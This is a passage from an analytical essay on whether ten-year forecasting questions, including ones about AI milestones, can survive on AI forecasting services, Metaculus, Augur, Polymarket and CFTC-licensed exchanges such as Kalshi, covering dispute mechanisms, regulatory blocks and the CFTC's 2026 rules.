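The objection that AI systems may be mostly repeating the crowd's forecasts has held up better. ForecastBench shows them the current market price for some questions, and Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* examined 527 entries on the benchmark and found that 442 scored worse than the market price they had received, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that mostly repeats a crowd's forecast can match skilled humans, but it can't replace the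 crowd.

Copying probably isn't the whole explanation, because the bots in FutureEval came close to the Pros' forecasts without having access to them. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) and noted that bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. He calls such tournaments "exhibition results" rather than strict tests.

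### Whether crowd sites still have a job

A single AI forecast is now very cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes paying a company called FutureSearch $8 to estimate the chance that Americans' rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Its system answered 7% in five minutes and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. At $8 each, monthly forecasts for ten years would cost $960. A bot can also renew its forecasts automatically, whereas the weak point of a ten-year question on Metaculus is that people forget to renew theirs.

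So a client who only wants a probability has much less reason to pay for a crowd. The volunteers may also lose interest if bots keep taking the top places, though the Cup's growth to 1,130 entrants in spring 2026 suggests they haven't yet.

But there was nobody to check the $8 forecast. One difficulty FutureSearch's system listed was that the United States doesn't routinely measure how many colds people catch, so it might be impossible to tell in 2040 whether the rate had halved. Someone would have to write resolution criteria that avoid this problem, keep the forecasts and decide the answer. Metaculus already does this work, and AI forecasting increases the demand for it. ForecastBench takes questions from Metaculus, Manifold and RAND's site. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy, compares forecasts from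 experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies.

Questions about AI give a crowd site another reason to continue. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it soon solved one. Rosenberg also found experts and superforecasters too cautious about AI. If bots and humans share a bias, their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right, and a public record of who was less wrong becomes more valuable.

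The new work has brought in some money, but mostly for short questions, because a developer who wants to know whether this year's model forecasts well can't wait until 2036 to find out. The spring bot tournament offered outside developers $50,000 in prizes, ten times the prize pool of the autumn Cup, and all its questions settled by May. ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after submission.

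## 2018 to 2026: markets run on blockchains

Metaculus avoids betting law by taking no cash stakes. Augur, a prediction market that opened on July 9, 2018, took stakes but had no company that a regulator could close. Its markets are smart contracts, programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. They run on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record of transactions copied across many computers. In *Ethereum-Based Blockchain Betting Platform Augur Just Launched* (Shen, 2018), Kyle Samani, an investor in Augur, said that governments couldn't stop it "even if they wanted to".

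Augur's developers were at least as worried about operators as about governments. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2015) point out in *Augur*, a paper they revised for the launch, that traders on an ordinary prediction market have to trust the operator not to steal their money and to resolve questions correctly. Augur's developers could not spend the money in its contracts, undo a trade or choose an outcome. That would have prevented a shortfall like Intrade's. Augur also had a past association with Ron Bernstein, the director who handled Intrade's closure, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Augur’s Planned Reboot May Capitalize on Rise of Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025).

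If the claim is right, a ten-year question on a blockchain can outlast both a hostile regulator and a bankrupt host.

### How Augur settles a question

The 2018 version of Augur works like this:

1. Anyone can open a market. The creator sets an end time, appoints a "designated reporter" to give the result, and names a source for the answer, which can simply be "common knowledge". The creator also posts two deposits, and loses one if the question turns out to be invalid and the other if the reporter doesn't show up.
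2. Traders lock up collateral. If one offers 0.7 ether (Ethereum's currency) for Yes and another offers 0.3 for No, the contract takes the whole ether and issues one share of each.
3. After the end time, the designated reporter has three days to report. After that, anyone can report, and the first person to do so collects the deposit that the creator has lost, if the report proves correct.
4. For the next dispute round, which lasts seven days, anyone who owns Augur's own token, REP, can stake it on a different answer. If enough people do, that answer replaces the reported one and another round begins.
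5. If a single successful dispute takes more than 2.5% of all REP, the token splits, or "forks", into one version for each possible answer.

Step 3 suits long questions well. If the designated reporter dies in 2031, the creator loses a deposit, but the question can still resolve without a foundation appointing a substitute.

The stake that a dispute needs in step 4 is B = 2A − 3S, where A is the total already staked on all answers and S is the amount already on the disputers' answer. Suppose the reporter stakes 100 REP on No:

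| Dispute | New stake needed | Total on Yes | Total on No |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report (No) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1, for Yes | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 2, for No | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| 3, for Yes | 600 | 800 | 400 |
| 4, for No | 1,200 | 800 | 1,600 |

After each successful dispute, the leading answer has twice as much staked on it as the other. If nobody disputes it again, the winners take the losers' stake, a 50% return that gives people a reason to correct a false report. The total stake doubles with each dispute after the first, so repeated disputes soon lead to the fork.

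In a fork, REP holders have 60 days to exchange their tokens for one of the new versions. Peterson and colleagues expect only the version that matches reality to keep any value, because nobody will trade on a market that pays out on false answers. Anyone who backs a false answer to the end should therefore lose the value of their tokens. But if the price of REP falls by 99%, so does the loss that deters a cheat, while the value of the ether or dollars locked in an open market may not have fallen at all.

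A fork also affects traders who had nothing to do with the dispute. According to *Migratable objects in Augur*, a guide to the second version, nobody can finalize the other open markets until someone moves them to the winning version of Augur. Anyone can move a market, and traders waiting for a payout have good reason to, but it doesn't happen automatically.

### What became of Augur

Augur's developers raised about $5.5 million in 2015 by selling REP, and by launch day the tokens in circulation were worth $377.3 million.

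The first markets used ether as collateral, which is a poor choice for a long question because the payout rises and falls with the price of ether. Crowdfund Insider reported ether approaching $5,000 in 2025, and *Harmony Shuts Down Layer-1 Chain* (Francis, 2026) reports that it was trading near $2,500 by September 2026. A trader who put up ether at the 2025 price could have been right about the event and still lost money.

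The second version of Augur fixed this by accepting Dai, a "stablecoin", or token designed to stay worth one dollar. The Block's *Augur sets launch date for v2 of its decentralized prediction market* (2020) gives the launch date as July 28, 2020, and says REP holders would need a migration tool to move to a new token. Each person who moved left one fewer to settle disputes on the old version. A ten-year question opened on Augur's first day would still have had eight years to run when its version became outdated.

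By October 2025 the old Augur website no longer loaded properly and REP had lost more than 99% of its value, according to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site. People had mostly stopped using Augur, though no regulator had closed it.

A new organization, the Lituus Foundation, began reviving the project in March 2025. Micah Zoltu, one of the 2018 paper's five authors, raised money to force a fork as a test. He wanted to reduce REP's owners to "the set of people who are actually paying attention", and expected 12 to 20 weeks of disputes before the fork. The foundation supported the test but took no part in it.

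The fork began in 2026 over a market on NASA's Artemis II moon mission. In June, according to Augur's *Phase 1*, token holders were in the fifth week of an eight-week round of rising stakes. They would then have two months to choose a version. The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a promotional article, warns that anyone who missed the window would be left with tokens expected to be worthless. In August, Staking Rewards' *AUGUR Staking* listed the token as "REPV2_YES_1", at $0.89. The name suggests, but doesn't prove, that the split had happened and that traders expected the Yes version to survive.

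Eight years after the launch, with the old website broken, a different group of people could still run the procedure the original developers had written, which supports part of the claim. It is weaker evidence that a trader's question would have been safe, because the holders who resolve Augur's questions can lose everything if they stop paying attention for two months. The foundation also appears to be moving away from running markets, since its next system will offer dispute resolution to other platforms rather than compete with them, according to The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi*.

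### Polymarket and its voters

Polymarket, which opened in 2020, also uses smart contracts, but a company lists the questions, runs the website and accepts or rejects orders. Contracts on Polygon, a blockchain linked to Ethereum, hold the traders' positions and collateral.

Polymarket also handed disputes to outsiders. When a question comes due, anyone can propose an answer and post a bond, according to Polymarket's documentation. Other people have several hours to challenge it. A contested answer can then go to the holders of UMA, a separate token, who vote over 48 to 72 hours. Their votes count in proportion to the tokens they have staked, so a few large holders can decide an outcome. (Markets on short-term price moves skip this and use automatic price data.)

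The dispute that drew the most criticism was over whether and when the United States and Iran would sign a peace deal. By June 15, 2026, people had traded more than $345 million on the question, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). Both countries had announced an agreement that weekend, and some traders thought they had won.

The contract due on June 15 had attracted $120 million of that trading. It required a "permanent peace deal", but the two countries had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* quotes the criteria, under which a deal counted if it stated that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signaled a lasting end to them. More than 99% of the voting power had backed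 Yes while the vote was still open, and Yes won.

The losing bettors were furious, and some threatened to sue (Ynet, *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*). Omer Agniyahu, who lost about $2,300, told CTech, an Israeli technology news site, that nobody had published a signed document by the deadline and that the text discussed before then only gave negotiators 60 more days to reach a final ceasefire. In July a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's way of settling questions is open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

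The Yes voters had a case. The criteria did not clearly require a signature, and "have ended" is easier to satisfy than the word "permanent" in the question suggests. According to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026), nine holders control half of UMA's voting power. If every holder had voted, a 99% majority would mean that at least 98% of the voting power outside those nine also chose Yes, so the nine would not have forced the result. But the losing side did not get a reasoned decision, and because the holders are anonymous, bettors cannot easily find out whether any of them had money on the outcome.

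An earlier dispute was over whether Polymarket's own American platform would launch before the end of 2025, on which traders had bet more than $59 million. In November the company let in a small group of testers, and Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes traders arguing over whether that counted as going "live". The question went to a token vote, although Polymarket could have said exactly what it had done. Many AI questions depend on whether a company has released a system, and may well lead to similar disputes.

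### The order of January 2022

The CFTC's first action against Polymarket targeted the company behind the site, not its code. On January 3, 2022, the agency ordered Blockratize, Inc. of New York to pay $1.4 million, stop offering unregistered contracts and wind down the markets on Polymarket.com that broke the law (CFTC, 2022). Polymarket settled the same day, and according to the law firm Proskauer, the CFTC reduced the fine because the company had cooperated.

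The CFTC knew that people could trade without the website, but DLA Piper (2022), another law firm, quotes the agency's finding that "substantially all trading volume" went through the site. Action against the website would therefore reach nearly all trading. A trader with the technical skill to deal directly with the contracts would have found almost nobody to trade with.

Polymarket had to certify by January 24 that it had wound the contracts down, and it had to let traders redeem their money, according to Tyler Boyce of the law firm Winston & Strawn. Holders had three weeks, compared with about six months for PredictIt's customers. Unlike at Intrade, no money went missing. But a contract on an AI milestone in 2036 would have ended fourteen years early, even though the blockchain was still working normally.

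Polymarket then kept Americans out of its main site. To bring them back, it bought a licensed exchange and a clearing house in 2025, which Dechert lists as Polymarket US and Polymarket Clearing. CFTC staff sent a no-action letter that September, and the American platform opened to invited users late in the year, according to cryptonewz's *Is Polymarket Legal?* (2026). On December 11 the staff dropped a condition that had kept brokers out of its trades. AP's *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) describes a well-funded campaign to win over the American public and regulators after what the article calls four years in exile.

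Polymarket therefore has two platforms, which would fail for different reasons. The American one depends on a license and a clearing house, as Kalshi does, and on the federal rules that the CFTC was rewriting in 2026. The global one still uses crypto wallets and faces growing pressure from regulators outside the United States.

### Blocks outside the United States

France's gambling regulator, ANJ, blocked Polymarket's global site in July 2026. ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* names the operator as Adventure One QSS Inc. and indicates that the regulator could reconsider if the company checks users' identity and location early enough to keep French players out. Polymarket challenged the block in court in August (Dawson, 2026, *Polymarket challenges French gambling regulator's blocking action*). The same month, Denmark told internet providers to block 98 unlicensed gambling sites,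 including Polymarket (Dawson, 2026, *Danish gambling regulator adds Polymarket to iGaming blacklist*). Lithuania blocked Polymarket in September, the first time it had blocked a prediction market (Mamudi, 2026, *Polymarket blocked in Lithuania*).

ANJ also counts Germany, Belgium, Romania, Switzerland, Poland, the Netherlands and Greece among the European countries that have restricted or blocked prediction markets. Spain ordered providers to block Polymarket and Kalshi during proceedings that it expected to last three or four months. Spain's order brought the number of jurisdictions with restrictions or bans to more than 30, according to Gizmodo. Spain's block on Kalshi shows that an American license doesn't help much abroad.

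Polymarket's documentation describes two levels of restriction by location. Users in "close-only" places can sell what they hold but can't buy more. In places that Polymarket "blocks completely", including those under American sanctions, users can't sell either. A trader whose country was completely blocked in 2030 would have to hold a 2036 contract to the end, however the odds changed. The restrictions apply to orders, so the trader could perhaps still collect a winning payout directly from the smart contract.

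### What has to survive until 2036

A trader who is willing to wait until the question resolves can be paid without the website or other users. The payout depends on a working blockchain, collateral that still has value and someone to resolve the question.

Blockchains can close too. In September 2026 Harmony proposed shutting down its blockchain and moving its currency to Ethereum, Francis reports. Moving a currency is fairly simple, since each owner gets the same balance on the new blockchain. A ten-year contract that holds two traders' money is harder to move, and possibly neither trader is watching. Ethereum and Polygon are much bigger than Harmony, so closure is probably the smallest of the three risks.

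The collateral is a bigger worry, because a winning contract pays one token meant to be worth a dollar. If the token has fallen to 80 cents by 2036, the winner gets 80 cents. Polymarket at first used USD Coin (USDC), which a private company issues and backs with reserves. In April 2026 it replaced the version of USDC on its site with its own token, Polymarket USD, backed one to one by USDC (The Defiant's *Polymarket Unveils Collateral Token to Replace Bridged USDC*). A winner now relies on Polymarket's token contract as well as the USDC issuer's reserves. Buffett and Protégé's original Treasury bond did not depend on companies in this way.

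The April change also shows how much power the company still has over a market written as code. To make the switch, Polymarket planned to cancel every open order, according to Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, and it introduced new trading contracts at the same time. Holders can move their old positions to the newer system only after the company registers the market, according to Polymarket's list of contracts. Winners can still redeem old positions once they resolve, even if they never move them. But if the company closed, nobody would be there to register the market, and the positions would stay on a system that other traders had left.

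Polymarket's users and the platforms that imitate it worry about the resolver, because a token vote needs voters with something to lose. Augur's token lost nearly all its value even though its voting rules stayed the same. If UMA's token did the same, buying enough of it to swing a vote could cost less than the collateral in a single large market. Polymarket and UMA have added some protection. OpenZeppelin, a security firm that audited the code connecting them, describes a system under administrative control, including a pause before anyone can propose an answer. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but it also means that resolving a ten-year question depends on the administrators still being there in 2036.

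Losing the website would harm the forecast more than the payout. Every trade would stay on the blockchain, leaving researchers a better record than Intrade did. But few people would trade without the site, so the latest price in 2035 might date from 2031 and be almost no guide to what people believed in 2035.

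## 2020 to 2026: licensed exchanges, the states and new federal rules

Polymarket had to buy a licensed exchange before it could serve Americans again. Kalshi, its larger rival in the United States, has operated under a CFTC license from the start. A license lets a real-money platform do much more than a staff letter does. The exchange can make a profit, admit as many customers as it likes and list questions on almost any subject, including AI. But exchanges, states and successive CFTC leaders have argued for most of Kalshi's existence over which contracts a license covers. On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a new rule that should settle part of the argument.

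### The Special Rule and Rule 40.11

The CFTC licensed its first prediction market, HedgeStreet, in 2004. By then, exchanges no longer needed approval for each new contract and could list one on the business day after certifying it.

In June 2010 the agency approved contracts on how much the film *Takers* would earn in its opening weekend. A month later, before anyone had traded them, Congress banned trading in box-office receipts as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, a large overhaul of financial regulation.

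The same act created the Special Rule, which lets the CFTC bar event contracts on crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. "Crime" means anything unlawful under federal law or the law of any state. The CFTC can add "similar" activities to the list by regulation, but by June 2026 it had never done so. Because the act says the agency "may" make such a finding, it can also let a contract on a listed activity trade.

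Congress left little evidence of what it meant by gaming. The only discussion was a short exchange on the Senate floor between Dianne Feinstein and Blanche Lincoln, who had written the rule. Lincoln said contracts on events like the Super Bowl would be "used solely for gambling". In April 2026, long after leaving office, she told the CFTC that the Super Bowl has "strong commercial value" because it affects advertising, clothing sales and hotels.

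The CFTC put the Special Rule into practice in 2011 with Rule 40.11, which barred exchanges from listing a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" an activity named in the rule. The rule did not define those activities or require a finding that a contract was against the public interest. If the CFTC thought a contract might break the rule, it could open a 90-day review and ask the exchange to suspend trading. It then had to approve or bar the contract. The law firm Cahill says nearly every attempt to apply the rule has caused a dispute.

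Read literally, Rule 40.11 banned any contract that mentioned war. The CFTC now maintains that the rule always let it choose whether to ban such contracts. When it adopted the rule in 2011, the CFTC said it had "determined to prohibit contracts" on the listed activities, but also that it would consider submissions case by case. This ambiguity later affected Kalshi's dispute with Nevada.

### Kalshi's election contracts

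The CFTC licensed Kalshi in November 2020. A month later another exchange, ErisX, tried to list contracts on National Football League games for sportsbooks that wanted to hedge. The agency opened a 90-day review, and ErisX withdrew the contracts one day before it was due to end. A commissioner later said that staff had already drafted an order to bar the contracts.

Elections were the other disputed subject. In 2012 the CFTC had barred election contracts from Nadex, formerly HedgeStreet. In June 2023 Kalshi proposed contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, and the CFTC rejected them on September 22.

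The agency defined gambling as staking something of value on a "game, contest, or contingent event", and concluded that the contracts involved gaming because an election is a contest. It also concluded that they involved unlawful activity, because many states ban betting on elections. It then found them contrary to the public interest, reasoning that control of Congress has no direct economic effect that a business could hedge with a yes-or-no contract, and that traders might spread false information to move the price. It added that it was not equipped to investigate elections.

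The gaming and crime arguments both concerned the act of trading rather than the event, so taken literally they would also have threatened contracts on AI. Anyone who buys a Yes contract on "Will an AI system do X before 2036?" stakes money on a contingent event.

Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington threw out the order. Cobb ruled that the contracts involved neither crime nor gaming, so she did not need to consider the public interest. The CFTC appealed but dropped the appeal in May 2025, after the presidential administration changed (Mayer Brown 2026). As a result, no appeals court decided what "gaming" covers, and other judges don't have to follow Cobb's ruling. Kalshi could list its election contracts, but other exchanges had to rely partly on the agency's new leaders agreeing with the ruling.

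### What a license requires when an exchange closes

A license also comes with duties that protect customers if the business fails, and Intrade's customers had no comparable protection.

The clearing house holds the customers' money. The Commodity Exchange Act requires it to minimize the risk that customers lose their money or get it late, and to invest it only where the risks are minimal. Because Kalshi's traders pay in full at the start, another trader's default can't reduce a winner's $1 payout. CFTC regulations also require an exchange and its clearing house to have enough resources to cover a year of operating costs. Those resources should pay for an orderly closure, but they would not keep a contract running until 2036 if the exchange failed in 2031.

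An exchange or clearing house giving up its license must give the CFTC at least 90 days' notice. The clearing house must explain how it will transfer or liquidate all open positions, and it must keep its records available to the agency afterward. Neither has to keep a contract open until the answer is known. If the clearing house liquidates a 2036 contract in 2031, the contract's holders receive an early settlement, as Intrade's customers did, although the money to pay them in full should be available. They would have less warning than the six months PredictIt's traders had.

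Transferring the contract would keep the question open if another host accepted it. A clearing house could easily accept a type of contract that it already handles, but a contract on an AI milestone with unusual criteria may have no equivalent elsewhere. The new host would then have to adopt the old exchange's terms and provide a resolver.

Owners can sell a licensed business as a whole, which may be better for long contracts. HedgeStreet's license has lasted 22 years through changes of name and owner, and the exchange now operates as Crypto.com. LedgerX, a licensed exchange and clearing house, belonged to FTX when the cryptocurrency group collapsed in November 2022. It stayed out of the bankruptcy with its customers' money intact, and another exchange company bought it in 2023.

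Bankruptcy of the clearing house would be a harder test of customer protections. American bankruptcy law puts customers ahead of most other creditors and divides the customer money among them in proportion to what they are owed. Congress designed this system mainly for people who trade through a broker, but someone who opens an account directly with a prediction market may be a member of the clearing house rather than a broker's customer. The CFTC saw this as a weakness, and in December 2023 it proposed that clearing houses keep members' money separate from their own. According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the agency addressed direct clearing again in its December 3, 2026 proposal on retail customers.

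The license also gives some protection against changed rules. An exchange must enforce a contract's terms and file any amendment with the CFTC. Traders can therefore learn of a change, but they cannot veto it. An exchange that closes has no duty to keep its prices and criteria on a public website.

### Federal swaps or state gambling

Kalshi began listing sports contracts in January 2025. By that December, customers were trading about $6 billion of sports contracts a month on licensed exchanges through 1.55 million accounts, according to CFTC figures that Gayed reports. That is roughly $3,900 per account a month.

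In November 2026 the industry's sports contracts reached $18.8 billion, slightly more than the $18.1 billion that Americans bet with online sportsbooks. *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026) quotes these figures from an analyst's note. States license and tax sportsbooks, but a federally licensed exchange can avoid the licenses and taxes, and can offer its contracts in states that don't allow sports betting.

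Whether states can stop this depends largely on whether a sports contract is a swap. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps on licensed exchanges, and swaps include contracts on events with a potential economic consequence.

The CFTC argues that sports qualify because games affect billions of dollars of business. It points out that Congress created the agency in 1974 to replace conflicting state rules with a single national system, and that Congress excludes things from that system by name, as it did with onions and box-office receipts. The agency adds that if states could regulate sports contracts, they could also regulate contracts on the weather or crop yields, which have traded for decades without much controversy.

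The problem with the CFTC's reading is its breadth, since almost every event has some economic consequence. If a contract on a football game is a swap, an ordinary bet with a Las Vegas sportsbook looks like one too. That bet would be illegal, because members of the public can trade swaps only on a licensed exchange. Congress would then have outlawed the whole sports betting industry in 2010, though no one recognized it at the time.

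Federal appeals courts have disagreed. In 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, heard Kalshi's case against New Jersey's gambling regulator. It wrote that the act "grants the CFTC exclusive regulatory authority over event contracts", a reading that favors Kalshi.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, California and seven other western states, ruled against Kalshi twice. In the Nevada case, it decided that Kalshi's sports contracts were sports wagers, not swaps. It upheld a lower court's decision to lift an injunction that had protected Kalshi from Nevada's regulators, and sent the question of election contracts back to that court.

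The second Ninth Circuit decision, in September, concerned two California tribes, the Blue Lake Rancheria and the Chicken Ranch Rancheria. The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act governs gambling on tribal land and puts sports betting in its most heavily regulated class. The court held that the tribes would probably succeed in showing that Kalshi's sports contracts broke this law on their land, and that the Commodity Exchange Act did not override it.

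The CFTC's *Event Contracts; Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Action* (2026) lists more pending cases, with appeals in the Third, Fourth and Ninth Circuits and lower-court cases in Nevada and Illinois. The Fourth Circuit case came from Maryland, where a federal judge had refused to protect Kalshi in August 2025.

The Supreme Court is more likely to take a case when appeals courts disagree. By mid-October, states, the National Football League and others were urging it to consider sports contracts, according to ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026). In early December, Kalshi was still preparing its own petition against the Ninth Circuit's Nevada ruling.

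Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, told the Ninth Circuit that the CFTC's new rule makes the Nevada ruling "moot". The court had relied heavily on Rule 40.11, which it read as a complete ban on contracts that involve gaming, and had written that its reading would apply only until the CFTC amended the rule. The new version is clearly not a complete ban. This helps Kalshi, but it doesn't address the finding that sports contracts are not swaps. If they aren't swaps, the CFTC's rules on which swaps may trade can't protect them from Nevada. The new rule was also not yet in force when Havemann wrote.

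A contract on an AI milestone is much easier to defend as a swap. Such milestones have obvious economic consequences because companies invest, hire and buy computing power according to what they expect AI to do. A ruling limited to sports would not affect these contracts. But the Ninth Circuit did not simply accept election contracts either, and a broad ruling that event contracts are bets unless they hedge a business risk could raise doubts about some AI questions too. A contract on whether an AI system will win a poetry prize before 2036 would be harder to defend than one on AI and unemployment.

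### The rules of 2026

The CFTC, under Chairman Michael Selig, spent 2026 replacing its old policy in stages.

The CFTC began by withdrawing a 2024 proposal that would have declared every contract on a listed activity contrary to the public interest, without reviewing each one. The February 6 notice cited the conflicts with states as the reason. Selig cast the only vote on a commission that has five seats by law. In March the agency asked for comments on prediction markets and received about 3,500, roughly 300 of them detailed.

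On June 10 the CFTC proposed a new version of Rule 40.11. The proposal treated gaming as a recreational activity with rules and measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*. It classed elections and awards as contests, not gaming. Contracts on games of pure chance, war, assassination or terrorism would very probably fail the public-interest test. The agency also said its reasoning in the 2012 Nadex order had been wrong.

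On October 9 the CFTC issued two measures on the definition of a swap. One excluded bets with licensed sportsbooks and took effect on publication, according to *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026). The other proposed to write event contracts into the definition. Together they answer the objection that the CFTC's reading would make every sportsbook illegal, but they do so by treating very similar bets on the same game differently. The agency's best justification for the difference is that a sportsbook sets its own odds and takes the other side of the bet, whereas traders on an exchange set the price among themselves.

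Courts may not accept this answer, since they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of the law. The CFTC has a somewhat stronger position on "swap" than on most terms, because the Dodd-Frank Act told it to further define the word jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission. But an agency can't use a definition to change what Congress wrote, and courts will decide whether the CFTC has done so.

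Under a final rule of November 23, exchanges will report data on event contracts through the system for futures from January 29, 2027, and will have to collect information on traders' identities (Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should help the CFTC detect manipulation, but it does little for members of the public who want a lasting record of prices.

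The retail proposal of December 3 would restrict advertising, undisclosed paid promotion by influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style displays of odds, and payment by credit card. These limits would mostly affect how exchanges recruit sports bettors, but they might also reduce the income that helps support less popular contracts, including long-term ones.

### The final rule of December 4

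The next day the agency approved its new Rule 40.11. Under the rule, the agency considers whether a contract involves a listed activity and, if so, whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the agency will weigh benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and trading on inside information.

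| | 2011 rule | December 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Those that involve, relate to or reference a listed activity | Those whose settlement depends on something happening within a listed activity |
| Effect | Exchanges must not list them | The CFTC may bar them after finding that they are contrary to the public interest |
| Deadline to start a review | None | 10 days after listing |
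| Length of review | 90 days, or longer if the exchange agrees | Up to 90 days |

The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so early February 2027 is the earliest possible date.

The new meaning of "involve" makes the biggest difference. For example, a contract on whether the United States and China will sign a treaty limiting AI weapons refers to war, so a strict reading of the 2011 rule would have banned it. Under the 2026 rule the contract would not involve war, because it settles on whether the treaty is signed, and signing a treaty is not an act of war.

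The deadlines also help long contracts. Under the June proposal, a contract would count as approved if the CFTC issued no order within the 90 days allowed, according to Dechert. If the final rule works the same way, a new contract would face most of its risk under the Special Rule in its first 100 days, which is less than 3% of a ten-year term. Someone who buys in the second year could then be more confident that the agency won't cancel the contract because of its subject.

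The CFTC can still take action against an exchange for listing a contract that is easy to manipulate. Exchanges need not stop trading during the Special Rule review, so early buyers bear more of the risk. If the agency bars a contract after trading has started, it expects holders' positions to be closed out, which in June it described as the appropriate result.

### AI contracts on catastrophe, war and crime

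By June 2026 the CFTC had made only two findings under the Special Rule, both about elections, so its treatment of an AI contract can only be inferred. Most AI questions appear to fall outside the rule's categories of crime and war, because they concern events such as an AI system passing a test, earning a sum of money or proving a theorem.

The harder cases are questions about harm:

| Contract | Does it involve a listed activity? | Likely treatment |
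|---|---|---|
| AI causes a national power cut by accident | No | Outside the Special Rule |
| Criminals use AI to steal $1 billion | Yes, crime | Public-interest review |
| A terrorist group uses AI to make a biological weapon | Yes, terrorism | Very likely barred |
| An autonomous weapon kills soldiers in a battle | Yes, war | Very likely barred |
| An AI-related disaster kills a million people | It depends on the cause | Unclear |

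The Special Rule does not list catastrophe, and in 1992 the CFTC allowed futures on catastrophe insurance, which let insurers protect themselves against large losses. A similar contract on AI accidents that destroy property might be reasonable. But Lincoln said in 2010 that the Special Rule should stop people from profiting from devastating events, and a later commission could add similar activities to the list.

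The question in the last row of the table would be the most useful to people who worry about AI, and the hardest to list. A disaster that kills a million people could begin with an accident, a crime or a war. An exchange could try to stay outside the Special Rule by excluding deaths from war, terrorism and crime, but that would leave out some of the most important dangers, and the price would understate the risk. The exclusions would also make the question harder to resolve, because investigators might take years to establish whether someone had released a dangerous system deliberately.

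The crime category poses a different problem over ten years because it includes anything unlawful in any state. An exchange might list a contract on whether a company will train an AI model above a certain size before 2036. If one state banned such training in 2029, the contract would arguably involve unlawful activity. The ten-day deadline should protect a contract already trading, but an exchange that wanted to add a version for 2040 would face a new review with the ban in place.

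Manipulation may be a greater practical concern than the Special Rule. A company's staff could know months in advance that its next system will meet a contract's criteria, and its managers could choose the announcement date. The CFTC faced a similar problem in 2010 with contracts on the film *Takers*. It approved them on the condition that studios trading on their own films kept their traders apart from staff with inside information. Employees who compiled the box-office figures could not trade at all. An exchange could similarly bar employees of companies whose AI systems might decide a contract's outcome, but a ban covering friends and contractors would be much harder to enforce.

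### How durable the framework is

Selig called the December rule a "durable, transparent framework". The CFTC's record since 2008 gives reason to doubt the first word:

| Year | What the CFTC did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Asked how it should regulate event contracts | Received 31 comments and took no further action |
| 2010 | Approved box-office contracts | Congress banned them a month later |
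| 2012 | Barred Nadex's election contracts | In 2026 the CFTC called its own reasoning incorrect |
| 2023 | Barred Kalshi's election contracts | A judge threw out the order in 2024, and the CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025 |
| 2024 | Proposed a broader ban | The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2026 |

The staff letter to PredictIt went through a similar reversal between 2014 and 2025.

Rule 40.11 did last fifteen years, but the agency used the same words to bar election contracts in 2012 and 2023, then let exchanges list election and sports contracts in 2025. Traders had little protection when officials changed how they read the rule. The 2026 rule is more specific, so a new chairman would find it harder to reach the opposite result without formally amending it.

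The CFTC could amend the rule quickly, since it went from proposal to final rule in under six months. Courts expect an agency to explain a change of policy, and exchanges would probably sue, but neither would stop a determined commission. A contract that opens in early 2027 and settles at the end of 2036 will trade through the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032, and the winner of each can nominate new commissioners.

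Some critics think the rule restricts the agency too much. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses "industry-friendly regulators" of misapplying the act and burdening themselves with red tape. The criticism has some merit, because exchanges submit so many contracts that ten days leaves little time to notice a troubling one, and a future commission would have to work within that limit until it changed the rule. The same limit is one of the rule's main attractions for someone holding a 2036 contract.

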